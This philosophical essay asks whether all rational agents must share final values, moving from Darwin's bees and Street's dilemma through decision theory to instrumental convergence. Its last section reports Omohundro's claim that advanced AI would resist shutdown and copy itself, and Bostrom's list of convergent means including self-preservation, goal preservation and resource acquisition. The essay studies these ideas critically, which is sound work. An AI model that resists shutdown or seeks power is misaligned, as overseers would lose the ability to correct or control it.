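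Darwin answered both critics in his second edition. He said Cobbe had overlooked that the bee's instincts were acquired for the good of the community, and he hoped that few people's belief in the permanence of virtue rested on "so weak a tenure". He replied to Sidgwick that humans are intelligent too, and that many of the peoples he called savages had limited their numbers by killing infant girls, among other practices, so he doubted that a cleverer bee would choose a milder method.

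The three disagree about what reason can do. Darwin assumes that it makes an animal aware of its instincts and lets it compare them, so a more intelligent bee would kill drones more conscientiously. Cobbe assumes that reason grasps moral axioms that are the same for every intelligence, so the bee's conscience would be mistaken. Sidgwick assumes that intelligence tends to make an agent more humane. But the bee needs some concern for the drones before she will care whether a solution is mild, and Sidgwick has to say whether that concern would come from her intelligence or from sympathy she already had. If it came from sympathy, Darwin could agree with him. Darwin's answer doesn't settle the matter either, because Sidgwick said that the bee would *aspire* to a milder solution, and people who killed infants under the threat of famine may have wished for one. To test Sidgwick's claim, we would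 need a highly intelligent agent with no inherited sympathy for the drones, and humans are a poor substitute because they are social mammals.

Lillehammer argues that Darwin's answer to Sidgwick weakens his answer to Cobbe. If serving the good of the community justifies what the bees do, it also justifies infanticide wherever infanticide served that good, and Lillehammer doubts that Darwin would have accepted this. Wilson (2009), in *Darwinian Morality*, finds it less clear that he would have rejected it. She reports that Darwin regarded infanticide as a means of population control more sympathetically than celibacy, but allowed that his standard of the general good might need some limits "on account of political ethics". He did not say where the limits would come from, and if they came from human sympathy, a bee would have no reason to observe them.

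Sidgwick later found a better reply to the bees. In 1876 he argued that we cannot distrust the moral faculty merely because it developed over a long period, since every faculty did, including the one we use for higher mathematics. As Lillehammer points out, this doesn't address the worry that a different evolutionary history could easily have given us very different moral beliefs, which seems much less likely for elementary arithmetic. But in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick claimed to have found self-evident axioms, among them that the good of one individual matters no more than the good of any other from the point of view of the universe. If the axioms are true and reason can grasp them, people reared like bees would have failed to see a truth, just as they might have failed to discover a theorem, and their existence would cast no more doubt on ethics than on geometry.

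This would be a value derived from reason, so it matters whether such axioms exist. Lillehammer objects that the axioms may be too abstract to guide action without a further view about what is good. Sidgwick supplied one by identifying good with happiness, but Darwin did not accept that identification. Lillehammer also points out that Sidgwick admitted his axiom of prudence, which tells each of us to pursue our own good, can conflict with his axiom of benevolence, and that non-rational impulses would then have to determine what we do. A bee and a human could accept both axioms and still act differently, because their impulses differ.

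### Street's dilemma

The philosopher Sharon Street uses the problem of the bees to argue against realism about value. Realists hold that some truths about what is good, or what we have reason to do, do not depend on anyone's evaluative attitudes, such as desires, feelings of approval and considered judgements. A realist can say that the bees would be wrong to kill their brothers even if every bee approved after long reflection.

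*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) starts from the premise that natural selection has enormously influenced what humans value. People in very different cultures judge that they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay those who treat them well. Creatures who judged the opposite would walk off cliffs and attack their young, and would soon die out. Chimpanzees also seem to feel drawn to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them. Street thinks our ancestors inherited basic tendencies to feel that certain things called for certain responses, and that more reflective judgement was built on them later. She does not think we inherit the judgements themselves, since whether a person accepts "one ought to help those who help you" probably depends mostly on upbringing. She grants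 that her evolutionary claims are speculative, and warns against assuming that every trait is an adaptation.

The realist has to say how this influence relates to the independent truths. If there is no relation, selection has pushed our judgements in directions that have nothing to do with the truth, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they had ended up anywhere near it. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The realist would then have to accept that most of our judgements about value are probably mistaken.

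Suppose instead that there is a relation, because selection favoured ancestors who could perceive truths about value. Street replies that this is a poor scientific hypothesis. A creature that felt it had reason to feed its young would leave more descendants because it fed them, whether or not it really had such a reason. We can explain the tendency fully without mentioning evaluative truths, so adding them makes the explanation more complicated and no better. Perception of predators is different, because we can't explain why it helps to see a lion without mentioning the lion.

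Street concludes that truths about value depend on the attitudes of those who value things. On one view of this kind, your reasons depend on the judgements you would hold if your evaluative outlook were coherent. You could still be wrong about your reasons, but a coherent bee might have reason to kill her brother when a coherent human would not. In later work, Street accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula could have reason to torture people.

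In one of many realist replies, *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) argues that realism survives whether or not pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If this claim is true, evolution has probably led us close to the truth by accident. It made us take pleasure in various things and also inclined us to judge them good, so our judgements often match the facts even though evolution didn't select them for accuracy. If the claim is false, many of our most confident judgements are mistaken, and a realist should accept the sceptical conclusion instead of treating it as an objection.

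Skarsaune argues first from the supposition that pleasure is good, then from the supposition that it is not. One could object that he has no right to the first supposition, since the evolutionary story calls our confidence in it into question. But he doesn't assert it, and anyone who already believes that pleasure is good can use that half of the argument. It also seems hard to defend the reliability of *any* faculty without relying on some of its results. I think the reply shows that Street's argument cannot refute realism without a further view about which starting points we may trust.

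But Skarsaune's account does not give the realist a value shared by all rational agents. It holds that humans who know that pleasure is good know it because selection happened to connect their judgements with their pleasures. A creature whose ancestors evolved without that connection might reason perfectly and never discover that pleasure is good. Realism is a claim about what is valuable, and the realist would need a further argument to show that every rational agent must recognise what is valuable and care about it.

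### Would aliens want the same things?

Michael Ruse, a philosopher of biology, thinks Darwin's bees count against objective ethics. In *Building blocks of morality* (2020), he argues that an objective morality would hold however we had evolved, so we couldn't be certain that it doesn't require sisters to kill their brothers. We might live our whole lives ignorant of our duties, and he thinks nothing we could be so ignorant of would count as morality. In his view, an objective morality should be as accessible to people of every culture as 2 + 2 = 4.

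That last step is doubtful, because many mathematical truths remained unknown for most of human history, and some ethical truths might also be hard to find. Ruse is more plausible when he says that morality must be accessible enough to guide the creatures it applies to. A realist can accept this and still hold, as Cobbe does, that a sufficiently intelligent bee could discover that killing drones is wrong.

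Ruse had already asked about other planets in a 1985 essay called *Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?* If ethics is objective in the sense he describes in 2020, how the inhabitants evolved can't make rape permissible, although their biology might affect what counts as rape. On his own later view, morality consists of emotions that evolution gave us for getting along, so the answer depends on what the inhabitants are like. Cobbe distinguishes principles from their applications, and Andromedans might differ from us only in the applications. If they released eggs and sperm into the sea, as many fish do, and neither minded nor suffered when someone else's sperm fertilised their eggs, they might have no rule against unwanted fertilisation. They need not disagree with us, because none of them would be harmed or forced. For a real disagreement, they would have to suffer from being forced and resist it,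 but still have a conscience that approved. Ruse's view allows for such a conscience. Cobbe and Darwin disagreed about whether Andromedans who had one would be making a mistake of *reason*.

Still, aliens may be more familiar than this. Biologists speak of convergent evolution when distantly related lineages independently evolve similar features. Octopuses and vertebrates both have eyes with a lens that focuses an image on a retina, although their last common ancestor had no such eye. In *Life's Solution* (2003), the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris argued that such cases are so common that something like human intelligence was close to inevitable. Stephen Jay Gould had argued in *Wonderful Life* (1989) that if the history of life were rerun from an early point, it would turn out very differently. We cannot tell from the evidence which of them is right about other planets, because all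 known examples of convergence come from organisms that share one planet, one chemistry and many genes.

Even so, the case for some familiar motives does not depend on anything as specific as an eye. Street explains why humans value survival, kin and reciprocity by pointing to pressures that would affect almost any evolving population. Aliens that lived in groups and met the same others repeatedly would benefit from helping helpful companions and avoiding cheats, as well as from being wary of predators. They might explore new things and tire of old ones, so boredom could be widespread too.

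Love of kin has the most exact explanation. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton showed that selection favours a gene for helping relatives when

*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the relative, both measured in offspring, and *r* is their relatedness. For full human siblings *r* is ½, because a gene variant that one of them carries has an even chance of being shared by the other through their common parents. So selection favours giving up one child only if a brother or sister gains more than two. Beings that bud are genetically identical apart from mutations, so *r* is close to 1, and giving up one offspring pays as soon as a sibling gains slightly more than one. We might therefore expect the budding alien to love its siblings more than humans do. The same rule predicts kindness to kin in both species and a different strength of kindness in each.

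Suppose we visited a hundred planets and found that all the intelligent inhabitants feared death and loved their children. As with the rational beings who all enjoyed company, shared selection pressures could explain this without reason requiring either motive. The same motives occur in animals that hardly reason. A shrimp darts away from a shadow, and a bird works itself to exhaustion feeding its chicks. If selection can produce caution and parental care in animals that cannot reason, it can also produce them in animals that can, even if their reasoning contributes nothing.

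Different selection pressures also produce different motives. Male Australian redback spiders somersault onto the female's fangs while mating, and Maydianne Andrade found in 1996 that males that were eaten mated for longer and fertilised more eggs than males that survived. Selection favours survival only to the extent that it helps an animal reproduce. An intelligent species descended from such spiders might regard being eaten by a mate as the proper end to a male's life, and its philosophers might assume that any rational being would agree.

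None of this shows that a value with an evolutionary origin can't also be a requirement of reason. The aliens on our hundred planets would presumably agree that 2 + 2 = 4, and they would have worked it out with brains that evolved. Lillehammer quotes Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher who follows Sidgwick, arguing that our capacity to reason evolved for ordinary biological reasons, but that once we have it we can follow standards of argument whether or not they help our genes. We can prove that 2 + 2 = 4 without considering how anyone came to believe it. But to justify the fear of death by arguing from "that animal will kill me" to "I have reason to run", we need the premise that I want to live, or at least that I want something I can't get if I am dead.

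## Whether rationality forbids any preferences about outcomes, time or risk

The relabelling proof shows that coherent agents can differ in any final value, provided that rationality restricts only combinations of preferences and never a single preference. In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, John Broome (1993) calls people who accept this proviso moderate Humeans. Extreme Humeans think that no preferences are irrational, even in combination. Moderate Humeans recognise two kinds of constraint on combinations. First, preferences about means must fit the person's ends, so someone who wants only to arrive early, and knows that the train is faster than the bus, would be irrational to prefer the bus. Second, preferences must be consistent with each other, and the standard example of this requirement is transitivity.

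Broome thinks that a Humean cannot stay moderate and must either give up even transitivity or admit that some single preferences are irrational. When he reprinted the essay in *Ethics out of Economics* (1999), he said it was aimed at the idea that reason can tell us which means suit our ends but cannot assess the ends, and he claimed that it shows this idea to be untenable.

### Maurice's holidays

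Broome gives the example of Maurice, who is offered two options at a time. He prefers going to Rome to mountaineering, staying at home to going to Rome, and mountaineering to staying at home. His preferences seem to go round in a circle, like those of the academic with three contracts.

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out the defence that Maurice could give. If he stays at home when he could have gone mountaineering, he will look like a coward. If he stays at home when he could have gone to Rome, he won't. So he counts these as two outcomes, and his ranking, from best to worst, is:

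1. home when Rome was on offer
2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. home when mountaineering was on offer

This ranking contains no circle, and it yields all three of his choices.

Sometimes a defence like this is obviously fair. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a friend offers you two pieces of fruit and will keep the one you leave. You take a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple, but between the two apples you politely take the small one. These choices are consistent if you care about being polite, because taking the big apple and leaving your friend the orange is then a different outcome from taking it and leaving her the small apple.

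But anyone can defend any circular preferences this way. Suppose Maurice describes every holiday by the alternative he turned down. He now has six outcomes instead of three, such as Rome rather than mountaineering and mountaineering rather than Rome. Each of his choices compares two of the six, and no outcome appears in more than one choice. Transitivity applies only when the same outcome appears in two comparisons, so his choices can't violate it, and neither could any other set of choices between pairs described this way. The academic could say the same about his contracts. The money pump wouldn't persuade him either, because he wouldn't regard a professorship he holds after turning down a better salary as the one he started with.

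In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people about a disease expected to kill 600. Most preferred a programme that would save 200 people for certain to one with a 1/3 chance of saving everyone. But when the same two programmes were described in terms of deaths, most preferred a 1/3 chance that nobody would die to the certainty that 400 would. A respondent could excuse even this textbook mistake by insisting that, to her, 200 people being saved and 400 people dying are different outcomes.

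Given Maurice's other preferences, transitivity would still require him to rank staying at home when Rome was on offer above mountaineering. But he could never face that choice, because if mountaineering is available, then staying at home means staying at home when mountaineering was on offer. Broome concludes that a Humean must allow any pattern of *practical* preferences, meaning preferences between things a person could actually choose between.

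Broome suggests two ways to avoid this. The first is to count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second is to let Maurice distinguish as many outcomes as he likes, but require him to be indifferent between any two that do not differ in such a way. If the two ways of staying at home do not differ in such a way, either rule makes his preferences circular again. Broome leaves open whether they do, since fear of looking like a coward may be reason enough to prefer one. His argument requires only that some distinctions are irrational to care about.

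Unlike the axioms, both rules depend on what the outcomes are. Suppose it is irrational to prefer one way of staying at home to the other. A preference for home over Rome is permitted, but it becomes forbidden if we relabel home and Rome as the two ways of staying at home. The rule also condemns a preference on its own, which moderate Humeans say cannot be done.

### Letting Maurice decide what matters

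James Dreier, who thinks that Humeanism has "very strong attractions", answered Broome in *Rational preference* (1996). According to Mamou, Dreier says we should ask Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering to home because he cares how the choice relates to the option he turns down. If he hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular, or noticed but didn't care about that relation, his preferences are irrational. If he does care, he will also rank staying home when Rome was on offer above mountaineering, even though he can never make that choice. Dreier tests only whether Maurice's preferences are consistent with one another.

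Mamou objects that the test can give the wrong answer. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome because being in Italy when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She distinguishes two ways of being in Rome, not two ways of being at home, so she doesn't need the extra preference that Dreier looks for.

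The natural repair is to require that an agent have *some* consistent ranking of the outcomes as she distinguishes them. Mauricette has one, from best to worst: going to Rome when she could have gone mountaineering, going mountaineering, staying home, and going to Rome when she could have stayed home. Mamou thinks this requirement would oblige people to check many comparisons they will never face. But if preferences are dispositions, as Gustafsson holds, Mauricette's ranking can be consistent even if she has never made those comparisons.

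Mamou replies that any use of decision theory starts from a list of outcomes and assumes that it describes everything relevant that the agent cares about. Maurice can't claim that the list with one way of staying at home and the list with two are both complete. If the shorter list is complete, his preferences are circular and he is irrational, but if it isn't, he is consistent. Which list is complete depends on what Maurice cares about, and decision theory has no rule for settling it. Mamou claims to have shown only that Broome's argument doesn't prove that some consistent preferences are irrational, not that all of them are rational.

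Together, these replies seem to make the moderate Humean view defensible. What an agent cares about determines which outcomes count as different for her, and her choices can be irrational by that standard. Any given agent would then be irrational to follow many patterns of choice, even though every pattern is rational for some possible agent.

This reply requires a fact about what Maurice cares about beyond the choices he makes. Economists who define preferences as dispositions to choose can't accept such a fact, so Broome's argument looks successful against them, but other Humeans can accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) mentions the option of settling the content of people's preferences by finding the best balance between simplicity and fit with the rest of their attitudes. On that approach, if Maurice has never minded seeming timid in any other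 part of his life, his excuse isn't credible.

The moderate Humean still has to accept as rational an agent who really does care about a distinction that seems to make no difference. The best-known example concerns time.

### Pain on Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a man who cares equally about his pains and pleasures on every future day, except that he doesn't care at all about those on future Tuesdays. He would rather have agony next Tuesday than mild pain next Wednesday, even though he doesn't think pain hurts less on Tuesdays. Parfit thought the man irrational, since the day of the week is no reason to mind a pain less.

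At any one moment, the man can satisfy all the axioms. His utility function gives no weight to pain on future Tuesdays, and the theory allows this. So if he is irrational, rationality includes a requirement on what to care about.

In her paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, Sharon Street argued that the man could be coherent. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell summarised and criticised her argument in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Street distinguishes two readings of the case. On the first, the indifference ends when Tuesday begins, and the man then minds his agony as much as anybody would. For the rest of the week he schemes to move his suffering to Tuesday, and on Tuesday he tries to undo the scheme. It is almost as if a new agent took over his body once a week, so the scheming may seem wrong because it is cruel rather than because it is irrational.

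Alternatively, the man may stay indifferent throughout Tuesday itself. Street argues that if we imagine this case in vivid detail, the man no longer seems obviously irrational. He feels the pain but stays calm, as a Buddhist monk might distance himself from the heat of burning coals. He therefore does not suffer from the pain in the ordinary way.

Chappell replies that this calm man, whom he calls Indy, isn't the man in the original example. If Indy were locked in a dungeon with no way to tell the date, he might notice one morning that pain had stopped bothering him and infer that it was Tuesday. So his preference may depend on how the pain feels rather than on the day. He merely prefers to have his pains when they won't make him suffer, as most of us would.

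To remove this complication, Chappell imagines a man, Indy, whose experiences are the same all week and who is indifferent to pain on Tuesdays because they are Tuesdays. Indy can choose between two sessions with a machine that controls his experiences. One causes intense suffering on Tuesday while making him believe that it is Wednesday, and the other causes moderate suffering on Wednesday. If Indy is truly indifferent to pain on Tuesdays, he will choose the intense suffering, but Chappell thinks he then no longer seems reasonable.

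Chappell seems right that Street's calm man is a different case from the one in dispute. But his verdict on the remaining man rests on an intuition that Street need not share. She can accept a coherent man who chooses agony for himself on Tuesdays as easily as she accepts her coherent Caligula. She could add that we find his choice unintelligible because no creature we have met is like him. People do sometimes care about dates. A mother might rather be ill on any day but the anniversary of her child's death, and nobody thinks her irrational, because the date is connected with something else she cares about. The man's preference for Tuesdays has no such connection. A Humean can agree that this makes the preference very strange but deny that every value needs such a connection, since the human desire for sex doesn't rest on a further reason either.

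If Parfit and Chappell are right, a rational agent must not care less about a pain just because of its date. A man who cares about his future pain except on Tuesdays could comply either by starting to care about pain on Tuesdays or by ceasing to care about it on the other six days. So the rule does not require anyone to mind pain, and showing that every rational agent must mind it would take an argument about pain itself.

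### Pain that is over

Most people prefer pain to be in their past rather than their future, and hardly anyone finds this strange. Phillips (2021), in *Why Future-Bias Isn’t Rationally Evaluable*, quotes another of Parfit's cases. A patient wakes up in hospital. The operation he needs is extremely painful, and surgeons perform it without anaesthetic, then give a drug that removes all memory of it. The nurse can't remember whether he is the patient who had a ten-hour operation yesterday or the one who will have a one-hour operation later today. Parfit, imagining himself as the patient, would be greatly relieved to learn that he had the ten-hour operation yesterday, even though his life would then contain nine more hours of pain.

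Philosophers call this preference future-bias. The case also helps the Humean defence of Maurice, because it shows that there can be evidence about preferences between things nobody could offer. The patient can't choose which operation to have, but his relief is evidence of what he prefers.

Many philosophers think future-bias is obviously rational, and some think it would be irrational to lack it. David Brink disagrees. He holds that the position of a good or bad event in a life matters only through its effect on the value of that life. So he can think that a life that starts in disgrace and ends in honour is better than the reverse, but he rejects caring about whether the disgrace is now past or still to come. He also finds the bias arbitrary. It covers pains and pleasures, but he might well prefer a small disgrace in the future to a large one in the past, and we don't have the bias about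 the pains of people far away. Brink suspects that we have it because dread is unpleasant, and that evolution may explain it, since a creature can still do something about a coming pain and selection would presumably favour worrying about it.

Tom Dougherty argues in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason* (2015) that future-bias leads to irrational conduct. He imagines a woman called Victoria, for whom five hours of past pain count as much as one hour of future pain, and likewise for pleasure. On Friday she plans a free hour on Saturday. A tidy lawn is worth 15 to her, but mowing it would cause her 10 units of discomfort, so mowing scores 5. Sunbathing scores 10, so she decides to sunbathe. Once the hour is over, she divides the past pleasure and discomfort by five. Mowing would now have scored 15 − 2 = 13, while sunbathing scores only 2. She regrets her choice, although she values the lawn as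 much as before and remembers how pleasant the sun was.

In another example, she volunteers to clear rubbish from a riverbank, which she finds mildly painful. On Saturday she decides that five hours would be her fair share. After working five hours on Sunday, she thinks that this pain, now past, counts for only as much as one hour of future pain, so she still owes four hours. If she works those too, her nine hours count as 1.8, and she owes another 3.2. If she kept reconsidering in this way, her total would approach 25 hours.

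Dougherty hopes readers will find these changes of mind irrational, though he knows from experience that some won't. One reason to disagree with him is that the riverbank case depends on Victoria's method of accounting as well as her bias. She measures her contribution by how much she minds the pain *now*. A future-biased volunteer who measured it by how much the work hurt at the time would go home after five hours. Earlier arguments against the bias also depend on people having a second attitude. Dougherty had shown that people who are future-biased and averse to risk will buy a series of insurance deals that leaves them poorer and in no way better off. Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan showed that people who are future-biased and want to avoid regret will give up a larger benefit now for a smaller one later. Dougherty doesn't expect any single argument to settle the matter, but thinks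 that several together could reduce our confidence in the bias.

Phillips argues that both sides are wrong, because future-biased preferences are neither rational nor irrational. She thinks we can assess a preference only if the person could in principle work out, by reflecting on the alternatives, which is worth more to her. Someone who says he would rather sit on a round square than stand on a round triangle has not managed to imagine either, so it would be odd to praise or criticise his preference. For pains, Phillips thinks the person must be able to imagine experiencing each alternative, including every fact that matters to the preference. She argues that no future-biased preference meets these conditions.

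This would solve a problem that Parfit raised. Most philosophers think that it is irrational to prefer a larger pain to a smaller one merely because the larger one is further off. The obvious explanation is that a pain's timing doesn't affect how bad it is. But then we shouldn't care whether a pain is past, either. We can't justify caring less about past pains on the ground that we can't change them, because someone who is certain to be tortured this afternoon can't change that either, yet she minds it more than she would if it were over. If Phillips is right, we can condemn the bias towards the near without condemning the bias towards the future.

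But the conditions are stricter than consistency, since an agent could rank outcomes consistently without being able to imagine experiencing them. Phillips accepts that it may be best to reject one of the premises, though she thinks we would then have to give up something plausible about rational assessment. If her view is correct, future-bias is a contingent trait. An alien that minded past toothaches as much as future ones would then be as rational as we are, whereas it would be more rational than we are if Dougherty is right.

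### The Allais choices

Disputes about risk mostly concern whether the standard theory is too strict. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that many people make but that no one who maximises expected utility could make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version in which one of a hundred numbered tickets is drawn at random.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
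|---|---|---|---|
| **First choice:** safe | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| **First choice:** risky | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| **Second choice:** safe | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |
| **Second choice:** risky | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |

In the first choice, many people take the certain $2,400 because they don't want to risk getting nothing when they could have had a sure gain. In the second choice, they will probably win nothing whatever they do, and many prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400.

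By the independence axiom, the shared part of two lotteries should make no difference to how an agent ranks them. In both choices, tickets 35–100 give the same prize whether you play safe or not. If we ignore those tickets, the two choices are identical, so an agent who plays safe in one should play safe in the other. We can check this with utilities. Preferring the safe option in the first choice means that

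u($2,400) > 0.01u($0) + 0.33u($2,500) + 0.66u($2,400)

and subtracting 0.66u($2,400) from both sides gives

0.34u($2,400) > 0.01u($0) + 0.33u($2,500).

Preferring the risky option in the second choice means that

0.01u($0) + 0.33u($2,500) + 0.66u($0) > 0.34u($2,400) + 0.66u($0)

and subtracting 0.66u($0) from both sides gives exactly the reverse of the previous result. So no utility function fits both preferences.

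One response is to redescribe the outcomes, as Maurice did. Winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 may involve a regret that winning nothing in the second choice does not. If these are different outcomes, the shared part is no longer the only difference between the two choices, and the preferences don't violate independence. This raises Broome's problem again, since we could excuse any violation of the axiom in the same way. Humeans can again answer that the redescription is fair for people who really would mind the regret. But someone might expect no regret, care only about the money, and still have Allais's preferences.

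Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) defends this person. On her theory, $0 is equally bad in every lottery, but agents may differ in how much weight they give to the worse and better possibilities. An agent starts with the utility of the worst prize, which she is sure to get at least. She then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on her chance of getting it. With three prizes, from worst to best x, y and z, the value of a lottery is

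u(x) + r(p)[u(y) − u(x)] + r(q)[u(z) − u(y)]

where p is the probability of getting at least y, and q is the probability of getting z. The function r represents the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is lower than p, the agent is cautious, and gives less weight to improvements that she might not get.

Suppose an agent values every dollar equally, and r(p) is the average of p and p². In the first choice, the safe option is worth 2,400 to her and the risky one is worth r(0.99) × 2,400 + r(0.33) × 100, or about 2,386, so she chooses the safe option. In the second choice, the safe option is worth r(0.34) × 2,400, or about 547, and the risky one is worth r(0.33) × 2,500, or about 549, so she chooses the risky option. She therefore has Allais's preferences even though she doesn't mind regret.

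Buchak argues that such an agent can be perfectly good at pursuing her ends. Her desires determine how good each prize is, and her evidence determines how likely it is, but neither determines how much she should give up in the worst case to improve the best case. Expected utility theory fixes that trade-off in the same way for everyone, while Buchak thinks rational agents can differ on it, as they can differ in their desires. A common defence of averaging is that it gives better results over many gambles, but someone who gambles only once gets one of the prizes rather than their average.

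Critics can reply that the extra freedom leads to odd preferences. Our cautious agent values a fifty-fifty chance of $1,000 or nothing at r(0.5) × 1,000, which is 375, so she is indifferent between that gamble and $375 for certain. If a coin decides which of these she gets, she has a 25% chance of $1,000, a 50% chance of $375 and a 25% chance of nothing. By the formula, this is worth about $344 to her, so she would give up to about $31 to stop a coin from choosing between two things she likes equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rival theory, defended by Bottomley and Williamson in 2024, that also allows Allais's preferences but requires agents to be indifferent to this kind of coin toss.

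She also runs into trouble if the choice comes in stages. Suppose that in the second choice she will learn whether her ticket is between 1 and 34 before she has to decide. If it is, she can have $2,400 for certain or a 33/34 chance of $2,500, which is worth about 2,391 to her. She would then take the certain $2,400, although she now prefers the gamble. Foreseeing this, she would pay a dollar in advance to bind herself to the gamble, which she could have had for free by sticking to her plan. A defender of Buchak can answer that the agent should stick to her plan, much as Patricia could protect herself by taking account of what she had turned down.

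### Rules of indifference

If Buchak is right, rationality requires less than the axioms do. But if she is wrong, and Broome, Parfit and Dougherty are right, rational agents would have to maximise expected utility and ignore some distinctions between outcomes, including whether a pain falls on a Tuesday or is already over. These requirements would add to the thin theory, and they would mean that most humans are irrational whenever they feel relieved that a visit to the dentist is over.

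However, the additions about outcomes and time both require only that an agent be indifferent between x and y. We can therefore repeat the relabelling proof, provided that outcomes the rules treat as equivalent remain equivalent after relabelling, and outcomes the rules allow us to distinguish remain distinguishable. If the original agent obeys the rules, so does the relabelled one. The rules about risk don't affect the proof, because they concern how much weight an agent gives to chances, not which outcomes the chances are of.

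So for a human who prefers a life with sex to a life without it, we can still describe an equally rational alien who prefers the reverse. At most, these rules could forbid someone to want sex on every day except Tuesday for no further reason. He could satisfy them by wanting it on Tuesdays as well, or by not wanting it at all.

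## What is useful for almost any goal

A human who prefers a life with sex and an alien who prefers a life without it may still want many of the same things. In the earlier example, each assigned 1 to its favourite of three lives, 0.6 to the life with only music and 0 to the other. If each gets one of the three lives at random, with equal chances, its expected utility is (1 + 0.6 + 0)/3, or about 0.53. A pass that lets its holder choose a life is worth 1 to both, since each would choose its favourite. To get the pass, both would accept a 46% risk of ending up with the life they like least.

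The relabelling proof doesn't rule out this kind of agreement. The pass gives access to all three lives, and swapping the lives with one another leaves that set unchanged. So agents with opposed goals can want the same means if it leads to what each of them wants. Only an agent indifferent between the three lives would have no use for the pass.

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final values have reason to seek some of the same means. It became prominent in writing about artificial intelligence, because a designed agent need not have any of the motives that evolution gave to animals. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", by which he means tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". They include drives to improve themselves, to protect themselves,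 and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. The published version, Omohundro (2008), opens with a chess-playing robot. He claims that unless its designers take special precautions, the robot will resist being turned off and try to copy itself onto other machines. It would do so even if it didn't value survival for its own sake, because it can't win games while it is switched off.

### Intelligence and final goals

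In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom took up Omohundro's idea but disliked the word "drive", which suggests an urge. He points out that most people have good reason to file a tax return, whatever else they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Many people do feel an urge to have sex, though it serves few other goals.

Bostrom pairs convergence with the *orthogonality thesis*, which states that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". An extremely intelligent agent might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. To illustrate the opposite assumption, Bostrom quotes Yudkowsky on the covers of old science-fiction magazines, where a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist seems to have treated her attractiveness as a property that any observer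 would respond to, without asking whether a giant insect would find a human attractive.

The orthogonality thesis has some minor exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not about whether they are easy to build or equally likely.

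Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it in a more demanding sense. Parfit's man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays could plan impeccably whether or not he is irrational. Bostrom also argues that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if there are objective moral facts that every fully rational agent would comprehend, and even if anyone who fully comprehends them is moved to act on them. An agent might have perfect instrumental rationality but lack some other faculty needed to understand those facts.

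So a Kantian can accept the thesis and still say that the brilliant sand-counter is not fully rational. Cobbe could say the same of a bee that planned brilliantly and killed her brothers. The thesis conflicts with the claim that enough intelligence guarantees humane values, but not with Sidgwick's weaker suggestion that intelligence tends to produce them. It leaves open whether all fully rational agents share a final value.

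Bostrom argues for the thesis only briefly. If Hume is right that beliefs alone can't motivate, knowledge can't produce a new final goal without some existing desire. If Hume is wrong, an agent's existing desires might still override any motives its beliefs produced, or a very intelligent agent might not have the motivating beliefs. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. It begins with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that nobody could build in practice, then considers physically possible agents. The relabelling proof left open whether physically possible agents could have such arbitrary goals.

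### Five common means and their exceptions

Bostrom lists five means that he expects agents with widely different goals to pursue. One is staying alive. A composer who doesn't mind dying but wants her symphony finished has reason to look both ways before crossing the road. Another is keeping one's final goals, since the composer is less likely to finish if she stops caring about music next month. The other three are better cognition, better technology and more resources. Even an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check repeatedly that it had made them, if it gave up nothing to get those resources.

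All five have exceptions. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, mentions one agent whose only goal is to kill itself and another whose only goal is to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to improve its mind or hoard resources would only delay the second agent. Better technology can also harm a particular agent. Bostrom says the hand-loom weavers who opposed mechanised looms may have had good reasons, because the looms made their skills obsolete.

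Gallow gives a counterexample to the claim that keeping one's goals helps to achieve them. An agent's only goal is to push the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pushing it will make her want only to push the right button, and pushing the right button will change her back. She could preserve her present goal only by never pushing the left button, which is the worst way to achieve that goal.

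These cases are consistent with Bostrom's claim, which is only that the means are useful for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. But he infers from this that many intelligent agents are likely to *pursue* them, and that inference is more doubtful. Thorstad (2026) separates the two claims in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him too, but he would rather have the time it would take to become one. He also argues that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says that a much more intelligent agent could get rich with very little downside is already assuming something about that agent's desires.

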